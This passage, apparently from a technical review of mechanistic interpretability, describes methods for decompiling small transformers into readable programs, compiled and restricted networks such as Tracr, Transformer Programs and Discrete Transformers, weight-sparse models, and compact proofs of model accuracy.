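The same lines work for a string of any length up to the limit, whereas a circuit is usually a diagram of connections between particular positions. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues point out that a circuit for this task would have to connect the output to every position, because the matching pair of tokens could be anywhere in the string.

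Copying backwards requires retrieving the token before the earlier occurrence instead of the one after it. Suppose the input is 7 2 5 and the model has output 5 2 so far. The program finds positions that hold a 2 and retrieves the previous token stored there. The 2 in the input stores a 7, the right answer. But the current position also holds a 2, and its previous token is 5, so the head would retrieve 7 and 5 in equal amounts. The program avoids this by storing the separator, instead of the previous token, at every position after the separator.

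A harder copying task allows repeated tokens as long as no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, as in 3 1 3 2. After the output 3 1 3, the current token alone doesn't determine the next one, because 3 is followed by both 1 and 2 in the sequence, so the program has to match the last two tokens.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found that one model did this in two different ways during training. At step 3,300, one selector matches the current token and another matches the token before it. Their scores add up, so a position where both match gets the most attention. In the final model, an MLP first combines each token and the two before it into a single variable with one entry for every possible triple. The final program is much harder to read. With about 20 tokens there are about 8,000 triples, so its selector is a table with tens of millions of entries. Both versions of the model get over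 99% of long inputs right, so the algorithm kept changing after performance had levelled off.

### Readable matrices outside the library

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and must output 12 13 14 15 16. A matrix with large entries one place off the diagonal maps each number directly to the next and handles every step except the first and the last. At the separator, attention heads select the smaller of the two numbers, which is the first output. At 16, the heads detect no larger number in the input, which raises the logit of EOS.

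This is a shifted diagonal, a pattern that a person can see immediately, but the library has no such primitive for output matrices, so the matrix stayed as learned numbers.

Sort is similar. Its single attention head has a table of scores over pairs of numbers. Keys slightly larger than the query score highest, and the scores fall as the keys get larger. For the input 10 15 4 9, the separator attends mostly to 4, the smallest number. The output 4 then attends mostly to 9, the 9 to 10, and the 10 to 15. No primitive expresses "the smallest number larger than this one", so the table stayed unmatched.

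The head often spreads some of its attention over the next few numbers as well, and an MLP picks the number with the largest share. The library's harden primitive can do this. But when no larger number is left, the attention spreads widely, and the MLP turns this into EOS. Harden can't do that, which is probably why the search didn't accept harden here.

### Brackets and other formal languages

Four of the formal languages consist of balanced brackets with a maximum depth of 2, 3, 4 or 12. The program for depth 4 is the shortest, with four lines. It averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the BOS marker. An MLP then applies three rules:

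- Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of BOS.
- A closing bracket is allowed if opening brackets are more common than closing ones.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

BOS occurs exactly once, so the program can use its share as the unit for counting tokens. After four opening brackets, the shares are 0.8 for opening brackets and 0.2 for BOS. The opening share minus the closing share is 0.8, which is not less than 4 × 0.2, so a fifth opening bracket isn't allowed. The MLP gives it a logit of about −9.6, where a negative logit means "not allowed".

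The margin shrinks as the string gets longer, because the share of BOS gets smaller. At the first opening bracket, the logit for another one is about 52. When the share of BOS has fallen to 0.01, that logit is less than 3, even though another opening bracket is still allowed. The model handles lengths up to 150 almost perfectly, but its accuracy might fall on much longer strings.

The programs for depths 2 and 12 use the same idea with more parts. Their heads weight opening and closing brackets differently, so the averages aren't simple counts, and other lines of the program compensate for this. The depth-3 model generalizes perfectly to longer inputs but didn't decompile.

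Three of the nine formal languages on which the method succeeded are not a real test of it, because they need no attention. For strings of 1s, the program is a constant. For strings such as 101010, and for runs of "a", "b", "c", "d" and "e" in that order, the current symbol determines what may follow, so one table is enough. All five failures are on languages that require earlier context. Excluding the three easy cases, the method succeeded on 6 of the 11 languages that had a length-generalizing model.

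### How much of a program consists of primitives

Across all the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. Most operations therefore still contain learned numbers or functions that a person has to interpret. Interpreting them is easier than in the original network, because the tables have named rows and columns and 88% of the MLPs have only one input.

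The replacements reduce accuracy only slightly on average. Mean match accuracy was 93% after each of the first two pruning stages, and 95% both after the third and in the finished programs. But many of the formal-language programs match their models on every input, which raises the average. For the 13 programs on algorithmic tasks, the individual figures average about 96% after pruning and about 94% in the finished programs.

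Two finished programs fall below the 90% standard. The two-layer program for interleaved majority reaches 80%, and the program from a two-layer counting model fell from 94% to 86% match accuracy. Both count as successes because their pruned versions passed. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a finished program above 90%.

### Repeating the training with different seeds

The table covers the eight algorithmic tasks with a length-generalizing model. For each model, it gives the full results for the ten copies that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained from different random starting points, or seeds. A graph is the set of connections left after pruning.

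| Task | Decompiled, of 10 | Length-generalized, of 10 | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Frequent | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Binary majority | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Interleaved majority | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Unique Bigram Copy | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Unique Copy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Unique Reverse | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the eight tasks had fewer programs than graphs. A program doesn't record which head or layer performs an operation, so two networks can use different heads for the same operation and still produce identical programs.

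The researchers also compared the matrices of models with the same graph, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two matrices have the same pattern. The average correlation was 1.00 for binary majority, 0.96 for Sort, 0.94 for Unique Copy and 0.67 for Unique Reverse. So models trained on Unique Reverse, which copies the input backwards, often have different matrices even when their graphs are the same.

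Some of the successes in the main results depended on a lucky random seed. Only one of ten counting models generalized to longer inputs, and none of the two-layer models for interleaved majority did, although the two-layer model in the main results reached 91.7%.

Rerunning the pruning on the same model changes less, as described earlier. The interactive website *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, shows the alternative pruning runs for each model so readers can compare the programs.

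### The link with length generalization

In the main results for algorithmic tasks, every model that generalized well, scoring at least 90% on the longest inputs, was successfully decompiled, and none of the others were.

Architecture doesn't explain which models decompile. Two of the counting models differ only in learning rate. Both have perfect accuracy at lengths up to 50, but at lengths 101 to 150, one scores 94.8% and decompiles, while the other scores 0% and doesn't. For copying backwards, a two-layer and a four-layer model both generalize and decompile, while another two-layer model does neither.

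In the seed study, at least 6 of the 80 models either length-generalized or decompiled, but not both. Two interleaved-majority models and at least one model for copying backwards decompiled without length-generalizing, which Bakalova's plain-language account says cannot happen. Three models for Unique Bigram Copy generalized but didn't decompile. Some of these exceptions may be near misses, since both tests have a cut-off at 90%.

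Saved checkpoints from training give another view. The table follows the Unique Copy model, with its accuracy in each range of lengths.

| Training step | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |
| 1,200 | 92.5% | 44.2% | 0.4% | No |
| 1,300 | 99.4% | 93.7% | 50.8% | No |
| 1,400 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 81.0% | No |
| Final | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | Yes |

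For Unique Bigram Copy, the checkpoint at step 3,300 decompiled and the six earlier ones didn't. The algorithm probably starts to form before the end of training, since a model that copies 99.2% of strings at up to twice the training length is likely to have learned most of an induction head already. The researchers conclude only that the varying scale in layer normalization still matters until training is nearly finished.

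### How much of the link comes from the method

One possible objection is that the method is bound to favour models that generalize. It searches for one short program that works at every input length, so a model whose behaviour changes with length will fail even if its behaviour on short inputs is simple.

Match accuracy adds to this problem because a program has to reproduce the model's answers at lengths up to 150, including the wrong ones. The counting model that fails to generalize gets 100%, 24% and 0% of inputs right in the three length ranges. If the test lengths are spread evenly, a program that always counts correctly would agree with this model on only about 41% of inputs, too few to pass. But this doesn't explain every failure. The Unique Copy checkpoint at step 1,400 failed even though, by the same calculation, a perfect copying program would agree with it on about 93% of inputs,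 which is enough to pass.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested the objection by trying again to decompile six models, using only inputs of the lengths seen in training. All six models scored at least 99.4% at lengths up to 50, but at lengths 101 to 150 five scored 0% and one scored 50.8%. Without the longer inputs, three of the six could be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalization with its linearized version still brought match accuracy close to zero, even on inputs the models handle almost perfectly.

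The objection is right about three of these six models. Their failure came from the longer inputs, where the varying scale of layer normalization starts to matter. The resulting programs wouldn't explain why the models fail on long inputs, because the programs no longer match the models there. The other three models seem to compute their answers in a way that the method can't simplify at any input length.

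A model fails as soon as constants can't replace the varying scale in its layer normalization, but this doesn't show that the model has no simple algorithm. The researchers therefore also pruned the failed models with their original layer normalization in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% match accuracy, which suggests that normalization is not the only obstacle. But this test also used lengths up to 150, so the models' mistakes on long inputs could be part of the reason.

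The researchers reply that nobody should expect these models to decompile. Earlier theory suggests that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve its task, so a model that doesn't generalize probably isn't running one. They describe the failures as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers" rather than a weakness of the method. This reply is partly circular, because the experiments are supposed to test the theory, and it can't also be the reason for trusting the failures. The successes don't have this problem, because researchers can run each extracted program and compare it with its model.

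They accept that the method could miss a short program if layer normalization can't be linearized or an MLP can't be split, but say this appears to be uncommon. In their conference slides, Bakalova and colleagues also say that linearization works for length-generalizing models. The main evidence against this comes from the formal languages, where five models score 100% on the longest inputs but the method fails because constants can't replace layer normalization's varying scale.

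Four of the five languages have short D-RASP programs that are close relatives of the ones the method found:

- **Brackets up to three deep** need the depth-4 program with a three in place of the four.
- **Strings of "a"s whose length is a multiple of four** need a small change to the program for even lengths. That program finds the position of BOS and checks whether the distance from it is even.
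- **Repetitions of "abab"** need the same check, because the distance from BOS again determines what may follow.
- **Strings without three 0s in a row** need only the current symbol and the one before it, which the shifted identity supplies.

These programs show that the method can fail to recover a program from a model that generalizes perfectly, even when the task has a short program. They don't prove that the method missed anything, because the trained models may compute their answers differently.

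The fifth language is the one mentioned earlier, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues note that the method's failure here agrees with theory, because C-RASP can't express this language. They also suggest that the model may have scored perfectly because the test was easy, since they didn't look for especially difficult strings. However, the limits of C-RASP don't explain why the method found no D-RASP program, because D-RASP is less restricted and can use positions. One selector could favour later positions and another could rule out the 2s, and together they would find the last symbol other than 2 in any string up to the length limit.

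## Tests on networks built or trained to be readable

When the D-RASP pipeline fails on a model that solves its task, nobody can tell whether the model contains a short program that the pipeline missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by compiling a program into a network's weights, so that they know in advance which program the network contains. They can also restrict a network so heavily during training that its weights convert directly to code.

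### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr*, the RASP compiler, first lists every value that each variable in the program can take. It then reserves separate coordinates of the residual stream for each variable, so the variables are orthogonal and can't interfere. A categorical variable, such as a token, gets one coordinate for each possible value, and a numerical variable gets a single coordinate.

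For example, a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x compiles to a network with 14 coordinates. Twelve of them hold the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one stores the answer. On the input "x a c x", the answer coordinate is 1, ½, ⅓ and ½ at the four positions.

To build an attention head, the compiler writes the selector's condition into the QK matrix. For the matching step of an induction head, the cell for a query "o" and a stored "o" contains 1, and the cells for "o" and any other stored token contain 0. The compiler adds ½ for the BOS token and multiplies the scores by 100. A query "o" then gives a score of 100 to every position that stores an "o", 50 to BOS and 0 to the rest. If two positions match, softmax gives each half the attention, and if none match, BOS gets nearly all of it. The OV matrix copies the chosen variable into the coordinates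 reserved for the head's output. The compiler turns per-position operations into MLPs, which act as lookup tables when their inputs and outputs are categories.

### Recovering the program

Tracr can compile any number of random programs, so a second network can learn from examples to translate weights back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to write each program from its compiled weights. The transformer's input was the list of weight matrices, each flattened into a vector and labeled with the matrix's shape and role.

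On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 73% computed the same function as the original, and 26% matched it token for token. In one correct output that didn't match, the only difference was that one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero. Both operations leave a count unchanged because counts are never negative.

The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks. When Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as some other program in the dataset. The test programs were random too, so many probably compute functions the decompiler had already seen in training. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled.

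Compiled weights are much easier to read than trained ones. Most entries are zero, every block comes from a small set of templates, and there is no layer normalization. Each coordinate has a name, so a compiled QK matrix already works like a token-basis table. The rotation described earlier would fill the network's matrices with decimals without changing its answers, and a decompiler trained only on unrotated networks would have had no such matrices in its training data. Thurnherr and Riesen accept that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and suggest compressed compiled networks as a next step.

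Compression can change the algorithm, however. *Tracr* reports compressing compiled networks into fewer dimensions by training a single projection matrix. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as one number instead of a one-hot vector. The source program therefore no longer accurately described the network.

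*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers meant to avoid this problem. They are trained so that changing an internal value should affect the output as the same change would in the compiled original. In the benchmark's tests of circuit-finding methods, an automated search called ACDC found the true circuits much more reliably than subnetwork probing, but was not distinguishably better than a gradient-based method. Subnetwork probing learns masks by gradient descent, as the pruning stages of the D-RASP pipeline do, so its poor results are a reason to test the pipeline on networks like these too. However, each network contains only one small algorithm, and finding the right parts of the network doesn't establish what each part computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from compiled programs and converts them into transformers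 whose weights are distributed like those of trained transformers.

### Training a network that converts to code

A compiled network contains only what a person wrote. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained networks on data, but allowed only weights that correspond to code.

A Transformer Program keeps each variable in its own coordinates, as a compiled network does. Each head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, whereas an ordinary second-layer head can combine 25 pairs of variables. A matrix of zeros and ones pairs every query value with a single key value. The head attends to the closest position with that key value, or to the first token if there is no match, and copies the value found there. Other heads count matches instead, and the MLPs are lookup tables. After training, each head converts to a short Python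 function made of `if` statements.

Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between separate options, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of them. A temperature sets how even the weights are. If two options have scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives them 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, but gives the first nearly 100% at 0.01. Training gradually lowers the temperature (annealing) and adds random noise so that lower-scoring options also get tried. At the end, each mixture is replaced by its top option.

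Using two layers with one attention head each, this method learned an induction head that made no mistakes on the test set. Friedman and colleagues also trained programs for seven algorithmic tasks on inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of the tasks, the best program got more than 99% of output tokens right. The programs aren't always what a person would write. One sorting program is about 300 lines long, and one of its heads attends to a 1 when computing early output positions and to a 4 when computing later ones.

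The restrictions usually reduce accuracy. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training, because they could write a perfect program by hand in the same format for many of these tasks. But the Transformer Program did better at labelling names in news reports, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

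### Retests of Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, gradually replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option exactly zero weight. They also blended the all-or-nothing attention rules with graded scores and gave the counting heads information about position. Their program for classifying questions was 827 lines long, down from 5,520, with almost the same accuracy (83.6% compared with 84.2%). The blended heads are more complicated than the original ones, so the shorter program isn't necessarily easier to follow.

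Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained 2,160 models of the original design for *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026). The table gives the percentage of output tokens that the best models got right.

| Task | Original, Friedman and colleagues | Original, rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive, Lai-Dang and colleagues | Original, rerun by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
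| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Count tokens that share a frequency | 98.4 | 66.8 | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Two kinds of brackets | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

The Adaptive changes produced their largest gain on the second task, but that gain is measured against a rerun that scored 32 points below the 2023 result. Lee and colleagues' best original-style model did at least as well as the Adaptive one on all four tasks. The comparison isn't exact, since the groups searched different model sizes, but luck and the thoroughness of the search seem to matter about as much as the design. On the second task, the share of completely correct answers ranged from 32% to 97.5% across five random seeds.

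Measuring accuracy per token also makes the programs look better than they are. On frequency ranking, they got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. On addition, they got 75.1% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. Changes to the training examples, along with larger models and longer training, later raised the share of correct complete answers on addition to 76.3%.

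A program can give completely correct answers on every test example and still contain an error. One such program reports how often each number occurs in its input. Given seven 4s, it counted seven but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer "seven" and the program had no label for it. Lee and colleagues ran another model of this kind on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would have had about a one in five chance of including any of the 42. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models got every input right.

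Replacing mixtures with single choices reduces accuracy further. At one point in training, an addition model answered 90.5% of problems correctly with its mixtures, while the program extracted from it then answered 14.2% correctly. Lowering the temperature further brought the final model to only 56.1%.

Being able to read a program also doesn't always mean understanding it. The frequency-ranking programs have more than 2,000 lines. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the right answer is 4 3 1, but one program answered 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to how the program uses the output of one line. That line counts the 4s correctly, but the weights that turn the count into an answer lower the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, so 4 takes second place as well as first. They could explain individual answers this way but didn't recover the whole ranking algorithm.

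### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for short formulas instead of long lists of rules. Each position in their Discrete Transformer stores a list of ordinary numbers, and each component adds a new number to the list. Attention heads only move numbers between positions. Each small MLP reads two numbers from the list and produces one. The final answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

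The choices of which numbers a component reads and where a head attends both start as mixtures. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data, by a constant factor each pass. As it falls, the sampling moves from softmax to sparsemax. By the researchers' formula, the sampling is already 91% sparsemax halfway through training, when the temperature is 1. They observed that the error drops slightly before the choices settle, so the model learns the task before its structure is fixed.

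They then label each head by testing two hypotheses on its attention patterns:

- **Fixed offset:** averaged over the validation data, most of the attention lies on one diagonal, so the head copies the number a fixed number of places back.
- **Windowed extremum:** the head usually attends to the largest or smallest of the last few numbers.

Some heads fit neither pattern. In the cases the researchers examined, no later component used such a head's output, so they could leave the head out. But they had to add a third pattern for a task that requires looking up a value by its key, and they had to keep soft attention for averages.

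For the MLPs they use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of inputs and outputs. Their tool, PySR, breeds and mutates candidate formulas. This is practical because each MLP has only two inputs. In the model that computes the parity of the last two bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), a head fetches the previous bit $b$, and PySR finds that the MLP combines it with the current bit $a$ as

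$$m=3.57\,(a-0.41)(b-0.41)-0.61$$

The output is $-0.56\,m+0.17a+0.17b$, after merging two heads that both fetch $b$. Multiplying out gives approximately

$$a+b-2ab$$

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The decimals in the extracted code hide an exact formula, and algebra is enough to reveal it.

Limiting each MLP to two inputs can make training harder. Computing the parity of three bits takes only two MLPs in sequence under this limit. The first combines two of the bits, and the second combines that result with the third. A two-layer model can perform both steps, yet it did hardly better than guessing until the researchers allowed three inputs per MLP. As with the Transformer Programs, training didn't find a solution that the architecture could express.

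Larger models also learned several copies of the same operation. The four-layer model's program for adding the last two numbers was 78 lines long. A small penalty on the output weights cut this to 22 lines.

### Comparison with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues compare their results with MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a 2024 method for recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They report that MIPS converts a trained network's hidden states into integers and then searches for formulas that connect them.

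On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS produces a perfect program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer does so for 20. Both fail on division by three, a simulation of magnetic motion, and balanced brackets. The Discrete Transformer also falls short on binary addition, with 99% accuracy. It reaches low error on five tasks that MIPS can't handle because their values are continuous, such as a moving average.

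The tasks come mostly from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules their formulas can't express, so their method would solve a smaller share of the full benchmark than 20 out of 24. The two methods also start from different networks. MIPS converts to integers after training, while the Discrete Transformer is restricted from the beginning.

Some of the tasks are easier than their names suggest. Parity of a whole string is one of the 20 successes, although no ordinary model trained by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues generalized to longer inputs on this task. For tasks that require memory, the Discrete Transformer can read its own earlier outputs, so it needs only the two-bit formula to compute the parity so far from its previous answer and the current bit.

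### Sparse weights instead of code

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes a looser restriction that works for small language models. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The operations have no fixed meanings, but each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them.

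For 20 simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that still did the task well. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP writes two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for any quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type.

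Other circuits are less self-contained. One model determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and then applying a threshold. The six channels in the researchers' account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the account omits other components with another 1,217 connections.

The researchers predicted that the model would stop recognizing that it was inside a nested list when the list was long, because the same number of brackets then gives a smaller average. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The D-RASP bracket program might also make it on very long strings. This is one of the few findings from a restricted network that researchers have checked on ordinary ones, although the ordinary models may make the mistake through a different mechanism.

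They also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an ordinary model. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and passing the change across the bridge made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote. The same kind of edit had a weaker effect in a second example, about ending a line of code with a colon.

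A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, reports a much less demanding change, passing each head's value vector through a sigmoid so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. When training also pushed the entries towards 0 or 1, 44% to 62% of them responded selectively to context, and the models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. The results come from one random seed at 125 million parameters, and the method doesn't produce a program. A selective entry may still respond to several unrelated things.

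### What a known answer can test

Compiled networks could show whether the D-RASP pipeline finds short programs that are known to be in a network. Researchers could compile short programs for the formal languages on which the pipeline failed, add layer normalization, and run the pipeline on the resulting networks. A failure would show a clear fault in the method, but a success would be weaker evidence that it works on real networks, because they lack the tidy structure of compiled ones. *Tracr* calls such tests a minimum bar for this reason.

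Restricted networks are better suited to testing what people can do with a program once they have one. The code of a Transformer Program performs the same computation as the network, so any error in the code is also an error in the network. This allowed Lee and colleagues to find the missing label and fix it by retraining.

But the restrictions also influence which algorithm the network learns. Zhang and colleagues showed this by deliberately changing the restrictions on Discrete Transformers. A model trained to output the larger of two numbers normally uses an MLP, but when they removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. For a simulated spring, hiding the two most recent outputs made the model learn a different but equivalent formula. In each task both programs are correct, and we can't tell from either which one an unrestricted transformer would learn.

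For example, the ordinary sorting model that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled outputs one number at a time and uses a table of graded scores to attend from each number to the next larger one in the input. The Transformer Program for sorting, from a separate study, outputs all the numbers at once. Even apart from that difference, its copying heads can each pair a number with only one other number, so a single copying head could not have learned the ordinary model's solution, because the next larger number changes with the input.

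## Mathematical analysis of single trained networks

Some networks trained without special restrictions, most of them tiny, also have matrices simple enough to analyze mathematically. Researchers have proved how accurate such a network must be, given the structure of its weights, and have derived from the rules of training why that structure appears.

### Copying

A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Its token-basis OV table, $M=U\,OV\,E$, then has large positive entries along the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would also detect copying within groups of related tokens, so they turned to eigenvalues. If $Mv=\lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same combination. For example, $v$ might be positive for plural words and negative for singular ones. The usual score is

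$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every eigenvalue is negative. For a random matrix it is close to zero. Here are four invented tables for a vocabulary of two tokens, with a column for each attended token and a row for each logit:

| OV table | Eigenvalues | Score | Effect of attending to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, 2 | 1 | Favours the first token |
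| $\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, −2 | 0.33 | Favours the second token |
| $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | −1, −1 | −1 | Favours the second token |
| $\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$ | 2, 1 | 1 | Favours the second token |

The last table gets a perfect score although its first token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a positive score guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treat the score as strong evidence of copying, not proof. The score also can't detect other simple patterns, such as the shifted identity, whose eigenvalues are all zero, which leaves the score undefined.

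The test takes little compute even for a large vocabulary, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $U\,OV\,E$ are the same as those of $V E U O$, which is 64 × 64 for a head of width 64.

The same score, applied to a QK table, shows whether tokens attend to copies of themselves. An induction head must match tokens and then copy one, so both of its tables should have positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found that this was true of every induction head in a two-layer model.

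*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applies the score to models with only 60 possible inputs. Each input contains two names and then repeats one of them, as in "John Mary Mary", and the model must output the other name. A one-layer model with one head gives each name a probability of about 0.5, while one with two heads gets every input right. In the two-head model, the first head's OV eigenvalues indicate plain copying. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts, which doesn't reveal much about what the head does. Adhikari determined its function by comparing both heads' outputs with the two names' embeddings. The first head mostly adds both names, and the second mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one.

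A head whose weights look like copying may have no effect on the behaviour in question. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) therefore treats its copying score as descriptive only and bases its causal claim on interventions, such as replacing the value vector at an earlier name and checking whether the head's contribution follows the substituted name.

### Ordering, and proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

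The token-basis QK table is almost a single outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_iv_j$. Its largest singular value, which measures the size of this part, is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. The query factor $u$ is nearly constant and the key factor $v$ rises steadily, so the score depends almost entirely on the key. Each step up the number line adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention by 3.44. The OV table is nearly diagonal, and its diagonal entries are on average about 22 higher than the others.

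The input 30 31 30 30 is a hard case because it has three copies of 30 and only one 31. The 31 gets $3.44/(3.44+3)$, or 53%, of the attention, and the 30s share the other 47%. The logit of 31 is therefore about $(0.534-0.466)\times 21.7\approx1.5$ higher than the logit of 30, so the model correctly answers 31. If each step multiplied the attention by less than 3, the model would answer 30.

To prove a bound, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads the weights and returns a number that can't exceed the model's true accuracy. The program's running time serves as the length of the proof. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why this is enough, ignore positions and multiply the right answer's lead over a wrong answer by softmax's denominator.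 The result is a sum with one term per position. If $c$ is the part from the largest and last numbers, and two other numbers contribute $f(t_1)$ and $f(t_2)$, then

$$c+f(t_1)+f(t_2)=\tfrac12\big[c+2f(t_1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[c+2f(t_2)\big]$$

If the model is right when both remaining positions hold $t_1$ and when both hold $t_2$, it is also right on the mixture.

Shorter proofs use the ordering itself. In simplified form, write the QK table as $A_{ij}=s_j+R_{ij}$, where $s_j$ is the ordering and $R$ is the leftover noise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between two entries in the same row of $R$. For every query, the largest number $m$ then beats a smaller number $t$ by at least

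$$s_m-s_t-\varepsilon$$

This guarantees a minimum amount of attention for $m$, and the gaps in the OV table turn that into a minimum lead in the logits. If the lead is positive, the proof counts the input as correct. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the guaranteed attention ratio between neighbouring numbers would drop from 3.44 to $e^{1.24-0.5}$, or about 2.1. The proof would then have to count 30 31 30 30 as a possible error, even though the model gets it right.

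| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, and assume the worst about the rest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also replace the QK table with a low-rank ordering | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the noise | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |

The last two rows use the same kind of approximation and differ only in how carefully they limit the leftover noise. At this size, the ordering doesn't make the proof shorter, partly because the proof must still multiply out the whole OV table. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to use the fact that this table is nearly diagonal.

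Noise is a bigger problem when it passes through several matrices. The researchers tried approximating the embedding, query and key matrices separately. Each approximation has only a small error, but proving a bound requires assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the bound was useless. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would make this a lasting obstacle for deeper networks.

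Random testing is a much better way to estimate accuracy than a proof. If a model gets all 3,000 random inputs in a test right, its accuracy is above 99.9% with 95% confidence. But testing can't rule out a rare failure, whereas a proof covers every input it certifies. The bound from a proof also measures how good the explanation is. For proofs of the same length, models whose QK tables were closer to a single outer product tended to get higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

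*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare two published explanations of networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. Neither explanation gave a useful bound on accuracy. A third, which accounts for structure the others missed, gave a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the proof ran three times as fast as checking every input.

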